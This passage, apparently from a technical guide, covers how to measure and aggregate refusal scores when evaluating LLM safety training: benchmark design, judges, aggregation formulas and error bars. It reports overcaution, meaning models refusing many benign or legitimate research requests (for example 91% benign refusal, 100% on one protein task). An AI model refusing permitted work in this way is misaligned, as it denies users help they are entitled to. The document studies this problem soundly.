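The score's usefulness depends on how closely the safe requests resemble the unsafe ones. If a group pairs requests for malware with requests for cake recipes, a model can score near 1 by refusing anything about computers. *XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe requests that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe counterparts made by minimally editing the safe requests. For example, a question about killing a Python process, which is a running computer program, becomes one about killing a person, and a model has to understand the request to answer the first and refuse the second.

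The difficulty of the safe requests also affects the scores. Llama 2, with Meta's original system prompt, fully refused 24 of 25 safe questions set in contexts such as video games, but only 3 of 25 about public figures and institutions. If one group's safe requests are mostly of the first type and another's are mostly of the second, the two scores will differ for reasons unrelated to which group was left out of training. Writing every group's safe requests by the same procedure reduces this problem.

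Weidener and colleagues matched requests even more tightly. Each of the 47 sets in their benchmark contains three requests for the same protein design task. In the benign version the target is an ordinary human protein, in the borderline version it comes from a dangerous pathogen, and in the "dual-use" version it is a toxin or comes from one of the most strictly controlled organisms. They checked that the three versions did not differ in length and that no technical keyword appeared in only one of them. They also wrote 15 requests with no legitimate framing, which every model should refuse.

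A test with only harmful requests is inadequate. On the leaderboard of Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, nine models refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous requests, but their refusal rates on benign requests ranged from 3% (Grok 4.20) to 91% (Kimi K2.6). Their refusal scores range from 0.97 down to 0.09.

The score also depends on which harmful requests are used. The leaderboard uses the clearly dangerous requests, and the paper uses the dual-use ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of the clearly dangerous requests and 17% of the dual-use ones, so it scores 0.92 by the leaderboard's method and 0.13 by the paper's. The dual-use requests come with a legitimate research purpose, and whether a model should refuse them is a policy decision. An evaluator should make that decision first and leave disputed requests out of the main score.

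Scores can differ sharply between groups even when refusal of harmful requests does not. The four Anthropic models in the paper refused every dual-use request in all eight types of task, but their refusal of benign requests ranged from 10.1% for predicting a protein's structure to 100% for making a protein more stable. If the dual-use requests count as the harmful half, the scores for those two tasks are about 0.90 and 0. The score of 0 comes from only three sets of requests. These were also finished models, trained without holding out any type of task.

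### Phrase matching and judges

With 200 reserved requests per group, testing seven models on each group (three held-out models, three all-groups models and the starting model) produces 1,400 responses per group and 11,200 in all. Few teams will read them all, so software has to label most of them.

The simplest method searches each response for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", but it can mistake an answer for a refusal. When someone asked GPT-4 how to dispose of a dead hamster, the answer opened with condolences, and the phrase matcher that Röttger and colleagues used counted it as a refusal. Phrase matching can also miss refusals worded in unfamiliar ways. Heimann and Jacob avoided it because it undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models, by an amount that depends on each model's style.

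This is a serious problem for leave-one-group-out evaluation because every fold produces a fine-tuned model, and the training responses may teach it to decline in words that aren't on the list of phrases. The starting model probably still uses common stock phrases, so the matcher would count its refusals correctly but miss some of the fine-tuned model's. The evaluator would then underestimate how much refusal carried over to the held-out group.

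The alternative is a judge, which is a language model or classifier that labels each response. Röttger and colleagues had people label all the responses in their study, then compared both automatic methods with the human labels. The refusal scores below, in percentage points, are calculated from their published rates. A partial refusal mixes refusing and complying.

| Model tested (2023) | People, full refusals only | People, full and partial refusals | Phrase matching | GPT-4 as judge, full refusals only |
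|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 82.8 | 81.6 |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 83.5 | 70.4 | 68.7 | 60.1 |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 77.9 | 77.7 | 51.8 | 58.3 |
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 61.5 | 40.4 | 49.6 | 54.6 |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 22.7 | 34.4 | 5.9 | 26.5 |

Both automatic methods rank the five models in the same order as people who count only full refusals, but phrase matching gives scores that are 8 to 26 points too low, and the GPT-4 judge's scores are up to 23 points too low. Errors of that size may be acceptable when ranking very different models, but a held-out model and an all-groups model may differ by only a few points. Judges have very probably improved since 2023, but the table is a reason to check one before relying on it.

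Judges should be somewhat independent of the models they label. Heimann and Jacob chose one from a different model family, and Weidener and colleagues used a panel of three from companies whose models they were not testing. Hosted judges can also become unavailable. Applied Scientific Intelligence had to replace two of its three for this reason, and it warns against comparing scores across the two panels. An evaluator who has saved the responses can label them all again with the new judge.

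A safety classifier is designed to detect harmful responses rather than refusals, so counting every response it rates safe as a refusal can badly miscount refusals. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, applied a list of refusal phrases and the classifier Llama-Guard to 91,090 responses to harmful requests. The two methods disagreed on 9,653 responses, or 10.6%. In 92% of the disagreements, the response contained no refusal phrase but Llama-Guard rated it safe. Some of these were probably refusals that the phrase list missed, and others were harmless answers. In the remaining 8%, the response contained a refusal phrase but Llama-Guard rated it unsafe, as might happen when a model apologises and then complies.

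### Responses that are hard to classify

Counting partial refusals as refusals would change the scores in the table above. Llama 2 with its original system prompt would drop from 61.5 to 40.4, because its answers to safe questions often began with a scolding. Mistral with the safety prompt would also move ahead of Llama 2 without a system prompt.

Weidener and colleagues used five labels: compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and no usable response. Direct refusals made up 29.1% of responses, but the refusal rate rises to 47.3% if everything except full compliance counts as refusal. The paper defines its headline rate inconsistently. The methods section combines direct refusals with unusable responses, while the results section combines direct with indirect refusals. The difference is small here because indirect refusals were 1.1% of responses and unusable ones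 1.3%, but the written recipe for a rotation should state which labels count as refusal.

One way to handle partial refusals is to calculate the score twice and check whether the conclusion holds both times. The harsh version counts them as answers to harmful requests and as refusals of safe ones. The generous version counts them as refusals of harmful requests and as answers to safe ones. Llama 2 with its original prompt scores 39.9 points under the harsh version and 62.0 under the generous one.

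Some models give safe answers that are not refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose among three kinds of response: a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out the dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. During reinforcement learning, the reward was the response's safety multiplied by its helpfulness, so a safe and useful partial answer could get a higher reward than a bare refusal. A model trained this way can have a low refusal score on harmful requests even if none of its responses are harmful. The evaluator should therefore record both whether the model refused each harmful request and whether its response was harmful.

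| | Content is safe | Content is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Model declines | Ordinary refusal | Declines, then supplies the content anyway |
| Model does not decline | Safe answer | Harmful answer |

The refusal score uses only the rows. A report should also give the share of responses in the right-hand column, especially if the starting model has had this kind of training. For safe requests, helpfulness is a useful companion measure. In OpenAI's evaluation, graders rated it from 1 to 4, and the researchers averaged the ratings over safe responses only, to keep quality separate from safety.

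Fine-tuning can also damage a model so that it produces nonsense, which a safety classifier may well label safe even though it is not a refusal. Lee and colleagues counted a refusal only if its perplexity under the original model was below 50. Perplexity is higher when a language model assigns a text lower probability, and garbled text usually has high perplexity. Endless repetition can have low perplexity, so they also checked for repeated word sequences.

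Weidener and colleagues counted empty responses as refusals in one part of their study, which is sensible for commercial models behind a content filter. But in a newly fine-tuned model, an empty response may only mean that training went wrong. It is safer to give empty and incoherent responses their own label and report how common they are in each fold. If they make up a large share, the score is a poor measure of refusal.

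### Checking the judge in every group

A judge that makes more mistakes in one group than in another can create a difference between groups that does not exist. Suppose that the judge recognises a share a of true refusals and wrongly labels a share b of the other responses as refusals. If the true refusal rate is r, the measured rate is

a·r + b·(1 − r) = b + (a − b)·r.

If a and b are the same for harmful and safe requests in the group, b cancels when the evaluator subtracts one rate from the other:

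measured score = (a − b) × true score.

For example, two groups might both have a true score of 0.82. If a is 0.97 and b is 0.02 in the first group, its measured score is 0.78. If a is 0.85 and b is 0.05 in the second, its measured score is 0.66. The judge's errors alone make the second group look 12 points worse. If the error rates also differ between harmful and safe requests, b no longer cancels, and the measured score can be higher than the true score.

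Responses in some groups may be harder to label. Weidener and colleagues compared a phrase matcher with their judges on 150 responses, 50 for each level of risk. The two agreed on all the benign responses and on 48 of 50 (96%) at each of the two higher levels. Every disagreement was a hedged refusal that the matcher missed, but two responses per level is weak evidence. The judges gave three different labels to 257 of 12,684 responses. This happened for about 3.4% of responses in the dual-use third of the data (143 responses) and 1.3% elsewhere.

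The researchers argue that this hardly affects the refusal rate, because the final label was a refusal or an unusable response in 256 of the 257 cases. That argument is weaker than it looks, because any three different labels out of the five must include at least one of that kind, and the tie-breaking rule picks the most restrictive label. The final label would have been a refusal or an unusable response even if two of the judges had thought that the model complied.

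A judge may also refuse to classify a response. In the XSTest study, GPT-4 refused to classify 11 responses, including instructions for murder and sexual assault. Such failures will be most common in the groups with the most serious harms.

Agreement among judges cannot replace a check against people, since several judges can make the same mistake. Weidener and colleagues had an expert review a tenth of the responses on which all three judges disagreed, which leaves open how often the judges were unanimous and wrong. A fuller check, repeated for every group, could go as follows:

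1. Draw about 100 responses, half to harmful and half to safe requests, from all the models tested on the group.
2. Have two people label each response from written definitions, without seeing the judge's label or which model wrote the response.
3. Settle disagreements by discussion, and record how often they occurred.
4. Estimate a and b from the final labels, separately for harmful and safe requests.
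5. If the judge does clearly worse in one group, revise its instructions and test it again on new responses.

In the XSTest study, two of three annotators labeled each response. Their labels agreed for 93.8% to 98.4% of responses, depending on the model, which suggests roughly how closely a judge can be expected to match people. When the groups are languages, the annotators must know those languages, and an English phrase list is useless.

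A purely random sample may contain too few of the rarer responses. If 46 of 50 responses to harmful requests are refusals, only four test whether the judge recognises an answer. The evaluator can draw extra responses from those the judge labelled as answers, then give them less weight when calculating a and b so that they count in proportion to their real frequency.

The judge's agreement with people should be kept separate by group, because an average can hide low agreement in one group. A judge that agrees with people on 98% of responses in seven groups and 80% in the eighth still averages almost 96%. If revising the judge's instructions does not help in the eighth group, people can label all of that group's responses. In the example with eight groups, they would read 1,400 responses instead of 11,200.

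## Combining the group scores into one number

A finished rotation produces one refusal score for each group, but a team choosing between two training recipes usually wants a single number for each recipe. Several formulas can supply one, and they can disagree about which recipe is better. Suppose two methods, A and B, have each gone through a rotation with six harm domains, with these invented scores:

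| | Fraud | Weapons | Drugs | Self-harm | Harassment | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| Method B | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Method A is clearly better in five domains but does badly on malware. In the formulas below, K is the number of groups, Sₖ is the refusal score of group k, and nₖ is its number of test requests. Σ and Π are the sum and product over all groups, and SD is the standard deviation of the group scores.

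| Aggregate | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size-weighted mean | Σ nₖSₖ ÷ Σ nₖ | 0.862 | 0.787 |
| Equal-weight mean | Σ Sₖ ÷ K | 0.817 | 0.785 |
| Geometric mean | (Π Sₖ)^(1/K) | 0.747 | 0.785 |
| Harmonic mean | K ÷ Σ (1/Sₖ) | 0.640 | 0.785 |
| Worst-group score | min Sₖ | 0.250 | 0.760 |
| Mean of the m lowest scores, m = 2 | sum of the m lowest Sₖ ÷ m | 0.580 | 0.765 |
| Mean minus a spread penalty, λ = 1 | equal-weight mean − λ × SD | 0.563 | 0.768 |

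For the size-weighted figures, we assume 100 test requests about malware and 180 in each of the other groups. A does better than B on the two ordinary means but worse on everything else.

### What the averages count

The equal-weight mean is the usual choice. *Towards Reliable Domain Generalization* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2023) describes the standard practice in domain generalization as reporting the result for every left-out domain and their equal-weight mean.

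If each group has 100 harmful and 100 safe test requests, the model makes 100 × (1 − S) mistakes in a group with score S, counting both harmful requests it answered and safe ones it refused. Method A makes 110 mistakes in 1,200 requests and method B makes 129, but 75 of A's mistakes are about malware. The equal-weight mean counts every mistake equally, so A's average gain of 14 points in the other five domains outweighs its loss of 51 points on malware.

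The mean also weights every group equally, so the result depends on how the evaluator defines the groups. If the evaluator splits malware into ransomware and spyware, and both keep the old malware score, A's mean falls to 0.736 and B's to 0.781. B now has the higher mean, although neither model has changed.

Weighting by size removes this problem, because the two halves together weigh as much as the original group. Cousins (2021) defends weights for this reason in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*. But the number of requests in a benchmark often reflects how easy they were to collect. With 300 malware requests and 140 in each of the other groups, A's size-weighted mean drops from 0.862 to 0.726, and B ranks first with 0.781. Size weights make most sense when the group sizes match the mix of requests a developer expects from users, because the mean then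 estimates how often users will run into a mistake.

A related shortcut is to calculate one refusal score from all the requests pooled together. This can give a good score to a model that fails in every group. Suppose a model refuses 90% of weapons requests and 10% of fraud requests, whether they are harmful or safe. Its refusal score is 0 in both groups. If the test set has 180 harmful and 20 safe requests about weapons, and 20 harmful and 180 safe requests about fraud, the model refuses 164 of the 200 harmful requests and 36 of the 200 safe ones. The pooled score is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64, which reflects only the model's ability to tell weapons from fraud. Even when every group has the same mixture of harmful and safe requests, the pooled score is a size-weighted mean of the group scores and can hide failure in a small group.

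### Geometric and harmonic means

The equal-weight, geometric and harmonic means and the minimum all belong to one family, the power means:

Mₚ = (Σ Sₖᵖ ÷ K)^(1/p).

Setting p = 1 gives the equal-weight mean, and p = −1 gives the harmonic mean. The result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. Economists use the same family to summarise how well off a population is. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) explains that for any p below 1, apart from complications around zero, moving some of the total from a better-off group to a worse-off one raises the result. In the example, A's combined score is higher than B's when p is above about 0.47 and lower when p is below that.

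Choosing p therefore means judging how much more a gain matters in a weak group than in a strong one. For method A, a small gain in malware raises the equal-weight mean by the same amount as an equal gain in fraud. The malware gain raises the geometric mean 3.8 times as much as the fraud gain does (0.95 ÷ 0.25), and the harmonic mean 14.4 times as much (3.8 squared).

Computer engineers argued in the 1980s about which of these means should summarize a computer's speed on several programs. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, recommended the geometric mean for results divided by those of a reference machine. Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, disagreed. He imagined three computers that each run two programs of equal length, taking 1,001, 110 and 40 seconds in total. Averaging each computer's speeds on the two programs makes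 the slowest computer look about ten times as fast as each of the others. The geometric mean gives the computers that took 1,001 and 110 seconds the same score. Of the three means, only the harmonic mean agrees with total time.

Smith judged a summary by whether it follows a quantity that people care about, which for him was time. The harmonic mean of speeds does this because speed is the amount of work divided by time. A refusal score is not a rate of this kind, and it is hard to name a real quantity that the harmonic mean of refusal scores would measure. The equal-weight mean at least follows the number of mistakes. Choosing the geometric or harmonic mean therefore has to be justified by a judgement that groups with low scores deserve extra weight.

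The geometric and harmonic means also break down when a score is zero or negative, like the 0 in Weidener and colleagues' biology benchmark. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, however good the other scores are. Two negative scores can cancel out, so four groups at 0.90 and two at −0.90 have a geometric mean of 0.90. If method A had scored −0.19 on malware, its harmonic mean would be about 52, although the maximum should be 1.

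Some evaluators might raise any score below a small positive floor to that floor, but the geometric mean then depends heavily on the floor they choose. If A scored 0 on malware, its geometric mean would be 0.437 with a floor of 0.01 and 0.298 with a floor of 0.001.

Shifting the scale so that no score is negative also causes a problem. The share of requests handled correctly, with harmful and safe requests counted equally, is (1 + S) ÷ 2, which runs from 0 to 1. This share contains the same information as the refusal score, yet A has the higher geometric mean on this scale, 0.898 to 0.892. Cousins points out more generally that there is no clearly neutral way to turn a measure of error into a measure of benefit, and that nearly all the functions satisfying the usual axioms need non-negative inputs.

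Cousins proposes combining the errors directly. For refusal, a group's error can be its shortfall from a perfect score, 1 − Sₖ, which is never negative. Taking the root mean square of the shortfalls (squaring them, averaging, then taking the square root) penalises large failures more than small ones. A gets 0.313 and B gets 0.216, where lower is better. Using the share handled correctly instead of Sₖ halves both numbers and leaves the order unchanged. Cousins also shows that such aggregates are easier to estimate reliably from limited data than the geometric mean, which is very sensitive to small errors in scores near zero. An evaluator who wants a smooth penalty for weak groups would probably do better with the root mean square than with the geometric mean.

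### The worst group and the lowest few

The worst-group score is the lowest score that any group obtained. Zhou and colleagues name it and the average as the two common ways to summarise results on held-out domains. The worst-group score is easy to explain, needs no weights, and does not change if a group is split into two halves that score equally well. However, it implies an extreme value judgement, because no gain elsewhere can compensate for a loss in the weakest group.

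The minimum depends only on the lowest-scoring group. A method that scored 0.30 in all six domains would beat method A by this measure, 0.30 to 0.25, although it would be far worse in five of them. A group may also score lowest because its requests are harder or because the judge makes more mistakes on it, in which case the minimum mostly reflects the test rather than the method.

The mean of the m lowest scores is a compromise between the minimum (m = 1) and the equal-weight mean (m = K). In the example, B wins when m is four or less, and A wins when m is five or more. Financial analysts call the same idea conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst cases, and researchers have adapted it to groups. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) defines it as the highest average error that any reweighting of the groups can produce if no group's weight grows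 by more than a factor of 1/α. With six equally weighted groups and α = 1/3, no group can have more than half the total weight, so the highest error comes from putting half on each of the two worst groups.

In that paper, α = 1 gives the ordinary average, but in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023), which proposes the measure as a more lenient alternative to the largest gap between groups, it gives the maximum. Readers therefore need to check which convention a paper uses.

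Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, seek a different compromise between the average and the worst case. They argue that models chosen for their average can do poorly on many domains, while models chosen for their worst case are too cautious because they guard against unlikely cases. They propose judging a model by the level its error will stay below, with a chosen probability, on a new domain.

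This works less well with six harm domains. If the evaluator reports the highest score that at least 80% of the groups reach, five of the six groups (83%) are enough, so A gets 0.91 and B gets 0.77, and the malware failure no longer affects the result. A 90% threshold requires all six groups, which gives the minimum. The method also assumes that new domains come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and its guarantee becomes accurate only with many domains. It would suit a test with dozens of languages better.

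### Worst-group training

The minimum is also the basis of a training objective, known as group distributionally robust optimisation or Group DRO. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, are the usual reference for it, although they credit earlier versions to Hu and colleagues (2018) and Oren and colleagues (2019). Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of error, over all the examples. Group DRO looks for the model θ that minimises the loss of the worst group:

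minimise over θ: max over g of Lg(θ),

where Lg(θ) is the average loss on group g. The algorithm keeps a weight for every group. After each step it raises the weights of groups with high loss, so that their examples have more influence on the next update.

They wanted to prevent models from relying on misleading clues. In one of their datasets, most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background and most photographs of landbirds have land. A model can do well on average by using the background and still fail on waterbirds photographed on land, which made up only 56 of the 4,795 training examples. The other datasets contained photographs of celebrities, classified by hair colour, and pairs of sentences, classified by whether they contradict each other. The table gives test accuracy in percent after the researchers tuned both methods.

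| Dataset | Ordinary training, average | Group DRO, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.0 | 93.5 | 63.7 | 91.4 |
| Celebrity faces | 94.9 | 92.9 | 47.8 | 88.9 |
| Sentence pairs | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.4 | 77.7 |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by between 1.4 and 3.5 points and raised accuracy in the worst group by between 11 and 41 points. But the gains depended on preventing the model from fitting its training data perfectly, for example by stopping training early. When Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence with the usual settings, the model had almost no loss on any training group, so group DRO had little left to reduce. On celebrity faces, accuracy in the worst group was 41.1% with or without group DRO. The same could happen in refusal training if a model learns to reproduce all of its training refusals.

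Every group in these experiments was present in the training data. Group DRO protects against changes in how common the known groups are, which is an easier problem than handling a group missing from training. The worst-group score of a rotation is also a different quantity, because each group's score comes from a different model. A model trained by method A on all six groups might still refuse malware requests well.

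### The case for averages

The minimum group score matters for refusal mainly because someone who wants help with a harmful task can look for the subject on which the model is weakest. This argument is strong when a weakness in one group can be used in another, as Khorramrouz and Levy found for hateful text. It is weaker for harm domains, because a person who wants malware gains little from a model that answers questions about drugs.

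The domains also differ in how much damage an answer can do. A score of 0.25 on requests for spam is a smaller problem than the same score on requests for biological weapons, but the minimum treats them alike. A weighted average can account for severity, if the evaluator is willing to choose the weights.

Averages use the results from every group and are less likely to depend heavily on the peculiarities of one. They also fit ordinary use better, because most people are not looking for a weak point and care more about the total number of mistakes, including refusals of safe requests. But the groups in a rotation stand in for kinds of request that nobody has collected yet. If a model does badly on one group in six, it is reasonable to expect failures among those other kinds too, and A's mean of 0.817 does not show this.

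### Rewarding even scores

A spread penalty lowers the combined score when the group scores differ. The form in the table subtracts λ standard deviations from the mean, and λ sets how much average performance the evaluator would give up for more even scores. B wins when λ is above about 0.13.

The penalty can lower a method's score when the method improves on one group. If method B's harassment score rose from 0.81 to 0.99 and nothing else changed, its mean would rise from 0.785 to 0.815, but with λ = 1 its penalised score would fall from 0.768 to 0.736. In general, this formula rewards lowering the score of any group more than 1/λ standard deviations above the mean.

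*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls the real-world version of this "levelling down". It criticises fairness measures that allow developers to reach equality by making the better-served groups, or even every group, worse off, and argues that researchers rarely do the measurement needed to justify this. Equal scores are good only if they are high. A model that refuses everything, for example, has a spread of zero because it scores 0 in every group.

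The argument for evenness is stronger during training, where evenness improves results on a new group. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) penalises the variance of the losses across training groups, even though this can increase the loss in the best groups. On the coloured digits, a model that relies on colour has uneven losses, because colour predicts the label better in some training groups than in others. Forcing the losses to be equal pushes the model to use the digit's shape, which still works when the relation between colour and label reverses. Once the evaluator has measured the held-out groups directly, this reason no longer applies, and a penalty on their spread needs a separate justification.

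According to the paper, the method also cannot distinguish a group that the model has learned badly from one whose data are inherently noisy, so it can force equally bad predictions in every group. A refusal test has the same problem if one group contains many disputed requests. Any method may score low on that group, and one that does better on the other groups would be penalized for the difference.

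Combining the mean with the lowest scores avoids the perverse incentive, because raising any group's score raises the result. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) describes such a mixture alongside penalties on deviation from the average. Giving half the weight to the equal-weight mean and half to the mean of the two lowest scores produces 0.698 for A and 0.775 for B. With these weights, a gain in one of the two weakest groups counts four times as much as a gain elsewhere.

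Spread is still worth reporting separately, because scores can vary widely between groups even when the average is high. In *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025) compared 13 model variants on 11 multilingual datasets and found that better overall performance did not necessarily mean fairer performance across languages. One of their measures is a coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. For the refusal scores here, it is 0.31 for A and 0.02 for B.

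### Headroom closed

All of these formulas combine final scores, which depend partly on how well the starting model already did. Headroom closed measures the gain from training as a share of the gain that was possible. If bₖ is the starting model's score in group k and a perfect score is 1, then

headroom closed = (Sₖ − bₖ) ÷ (1 − bₖ).

A value of 1 means training brought the group to a perfect score, 0 means no change, and a negative value means the group got worse. In the earlier drugs example, the score rose from 0.50 to 0.70, which closed 40% of the headroom. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) uses this measure for safety benchmarks and combines the results with a geometric mean, so a method scores zero unless it improves every benchmark.

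The measure can change which method wins, even though both start from the same model. The final scores of A and B are the same in every row below.

| Starting scores | Mean, A | Mean, B | Geometric mean, A | Geometric mean, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not used (final scores only) | 0.817 | 0.785 | 0.747 | 0.785 |
| Malware 0.20, other groups 0.70 | 0.649 | 0.367 | 0.504 | 0.342 |
| Malware 0.60, other groups 0.20 | 0.615 | 0.681 | set to 0 | 0.666 |

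With an equal-weight mean, subtracting the starting scores does not affect the order of the methods, because it lowers both means by the same amount. Division can change the order, because a gain of one point counts 2.7 times as much in a group that started at 0.70 as in one that started at 0.20. When malware starts at 0.60, division gives more weight to the group that A made worse, so B wins.

With a geometric mean, dividing by the headroom doesn't change the methods' order, because it multiplies both methods' results by the same factor. Subtracting the starting score can change the order. When the other groups start at 0.70, B gains only 7 to 11 points in each, while A gains 21 to 25. These small gains lower B's geometric mean more than A's poor gain on malware lowers A's.

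The geometric mean of headroom closed is also unstable near the starting level. If malware starts at 0.24 and the other groups at 0.70, A scores 0.389 and B scores 0.341. If malware starts at 0.25 instead, A has made no progress on malware and its score is 0. With 100 harmful test requests about malware, changing one of the starting model's responses is enough to move the starting level from 0.24 to 0.25.

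Fleming and Wallace's argument for the geometric mean does not apply to headroom closed. When evaluators only divide results by a reference, the geometric mean ranks methods in the same order whichever reference they use. Headroom closed subtracts the reference first, so the ranking can depend on the reference. Smith recommended calculating the aggregate before normalising. Here that means calculating headroom closed from the mean final score and the mean starting score, which always ranks methods in the same order as their mean final scores.

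The measure has two further problems when a group starts high. A fall from 0.90 to 0.25 gives −6.5, which can outweigh all the other groups in an average. A perfect score may also be impossible if some test requests have wrong labels. If the best achievable score is 0.90, a group that starts at 0.80 can close at most half of its gap to a perfect score. The measure is useful for describing how far each group moved, but the starting and final scores should appear beside it.

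### What to report

For each group, a report should give the score, the two refusal rates used to calculate it, and the starting model's score. Results for six or eight groups fit in one small table, and readers who disagree with the evaluator's aggregate can use the table to calculate their own. The report should then give the equal-weight mean, or a weighted mean if the evaluator can defend the weights.

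The report also needs one criterion that responds to weak groups. The worst-group score is the easiest to understand. The mean of the two lowest scores is a good alternative when the groups are small or one is known to contain difficult requests. The root mean square of the shortfalls is suitable when the evaluator wants every group to affect the result.

The evaluator should choose the criterion before seeing any held-out results and write it into the recipe, together with any weights, the values of λ or m, and the rule for handling scores at or below zero. Otherwise, a team could report whichever of the mean or the minimum favors its preferred method, and the number would still be accurate.

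The recipe should also state what to do when the mean and the weak-group criterion lead to different choices, as they do here. One workable rule is to choose the method with the highest mean among those that reach a minimum score in every group. The team would choose B if the minimum were 0.60 and A if it were 0.20, but if it chose A, it would have to explain why a score of 0.25 on malware is acceptable.

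## Sampling error and repeated selection

A rule such as choosing the highest mean among methods that score at least 0.60 in every group treats the group scores as exact, but they are estimates. A second rotation with different test requests, random seeds or groups would produce different numbers. When a team compares many methods on the same groups, luck has also usually raised the winner's score.

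### Requests, seeds and groups

Test requests are a sample of what users could ask about a subject. If a model refuses a share H of n harmful requests and a share B of n safe ones, the standard error of its refusal score, meaning the typical size of the sampling error, is

√[(H(1 − H) + B(1 − B)) ÷ n].

If a model refuses 90% of 100 harmful requests and 8% of 100 safe ones, its score is the difference between the two rates, 0.82, with a standard error of 0.04. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.74 to 0.90. Halving the width of this interval takes four times as many requests.

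The formula assumes that the requests are independent. Suppose the 100 harmful requests are five paraphrases each of 20 templates, and the model treats all paraphrases of a template alike. The sample then contains only 20 independent items, and the standard error of a 90% refusal rate is 0.067 instead of 0.030. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for such clusters that adds a term to the ordinary variance for every pair of items in the same cluster. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with paraphrases by resampling whole questions. It also cites Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small. With standard errors that small, an interval labelled 95% would contain the true value only about 57 to 76% of the time.

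Results also vary with the training seed. Averaging over three seeds reduces a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, near the top of the range that Heimann and Jacob found, to about 2.3. Extra seeds do not add requests, so an evaluator who treats three models' responses to the same 200 requests as 600 independent observations will report an interval that is too narrow. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, therefore keeps repeated answers to a question together when it resamples.

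Finally, the true scores differ between groups, so the mean depends on which groups the evaluator happened to include. This does not matter for a claim about the six listed groups. It matters a great deal for a claim about other groups of the same sort. If τ is the standard deviation of the true group scores, ω the standard deviation between seeds and s the number of seeds, the standard error of the mean over K groups is roughly

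√[(τ² + ω² ÷ s + v ÷ n) ÷ K],

where v is H(1 − H) + B(1 − B). The table uses the refusal rates above, three seeds, τ = 0.10 and ω = 0.04.

| Groups | Test requests per group | Test requests in total | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 200 | 1,200 | 0.045 |
| 6 | 2,000 | 12,000 | 0.042 |
| 6 | 20,000 | 120,000 | 0.042 |
| 24 | 50 | 1,200 | 0.027 |

Using a hundred times as many requests hardly changes the error, because it only reduces v ÷ n, which was already small. With six groups, the standard error would be 0.041 even with unlimited requests and seeds. Spreading the original 1,200 requests over 24 groups reduces the error much more, but it takes 72 training runs instead of 18.

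The value of τ here is invented, but measurements from another task suggest that differences between groups can account for most of the variation. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) tested four language models on a question-answering dataset in several languages. The variation between languages was 8.92 for Clarus-7B, against an average of 0.89 within a language, and 11.03 for TowerInstruct-7B, against 0.73. The within-language figures include variation from both the choice of questions and the randomness in the models' answers, so more questions per language would have made little difference to the total.

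Rankings also change from group to group. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) compared 15 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In high school macroeconomics the models fell into several distinguishable sets, while in abstract algebra their rank intervals overlapped almost completely. Readers usually want to generalize beyond the subjects, prompts and questions in a benchmark, but *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) warns that an interval calculated over a fixed set of these supports conclusions about that set only.

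### Folds share their training data

The formula for the mean also treats the K group scores as independent, but they are not, because their training sets overlap. With six groups, the fraud fold trains on weapons, drugs, self-harm, harassment and malware, and the weapons fold trains on the same list with fraud in place of weapons. Any two training sets share four of their five groups. With ten groups they share eight of nine, so adding groups increases the overlap as well as the number of scores.

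*A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) describes each observation as having two roles, as a test case and as training data for the models tested on other observations. A group has the same two roles. If many of the drugs requests are mislabelled, the errors affect the drugs score directly and the other five scores through training.

Suppose each of K group scores has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their mean is σ²(1 + (K − 1)ρ) ÷ K, but estimating it from the spread of the observed scores gives σ²(1 − ρ) ÷ K on average. With six groups and a correlation of 0.2, the true variance is 2.5 times the average estimate, so the confidence interval should be about 1.6 times as wide.

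The evaluator can't correct this by estimating ρ from the same rotation. If the shared training data raised all six scores by five points, the spread between them would stay the same, so the evaluator couldn't detect the shift from the results. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator of the variance of ordinary cross-validation is unbiased for every distribution of data. That variance depends on the variance of a single error, the covariance of errors within a fold and the covariance of errors in different folds. Bates and colleagues explain that the usual interval fails because it sets both covariances to zero.

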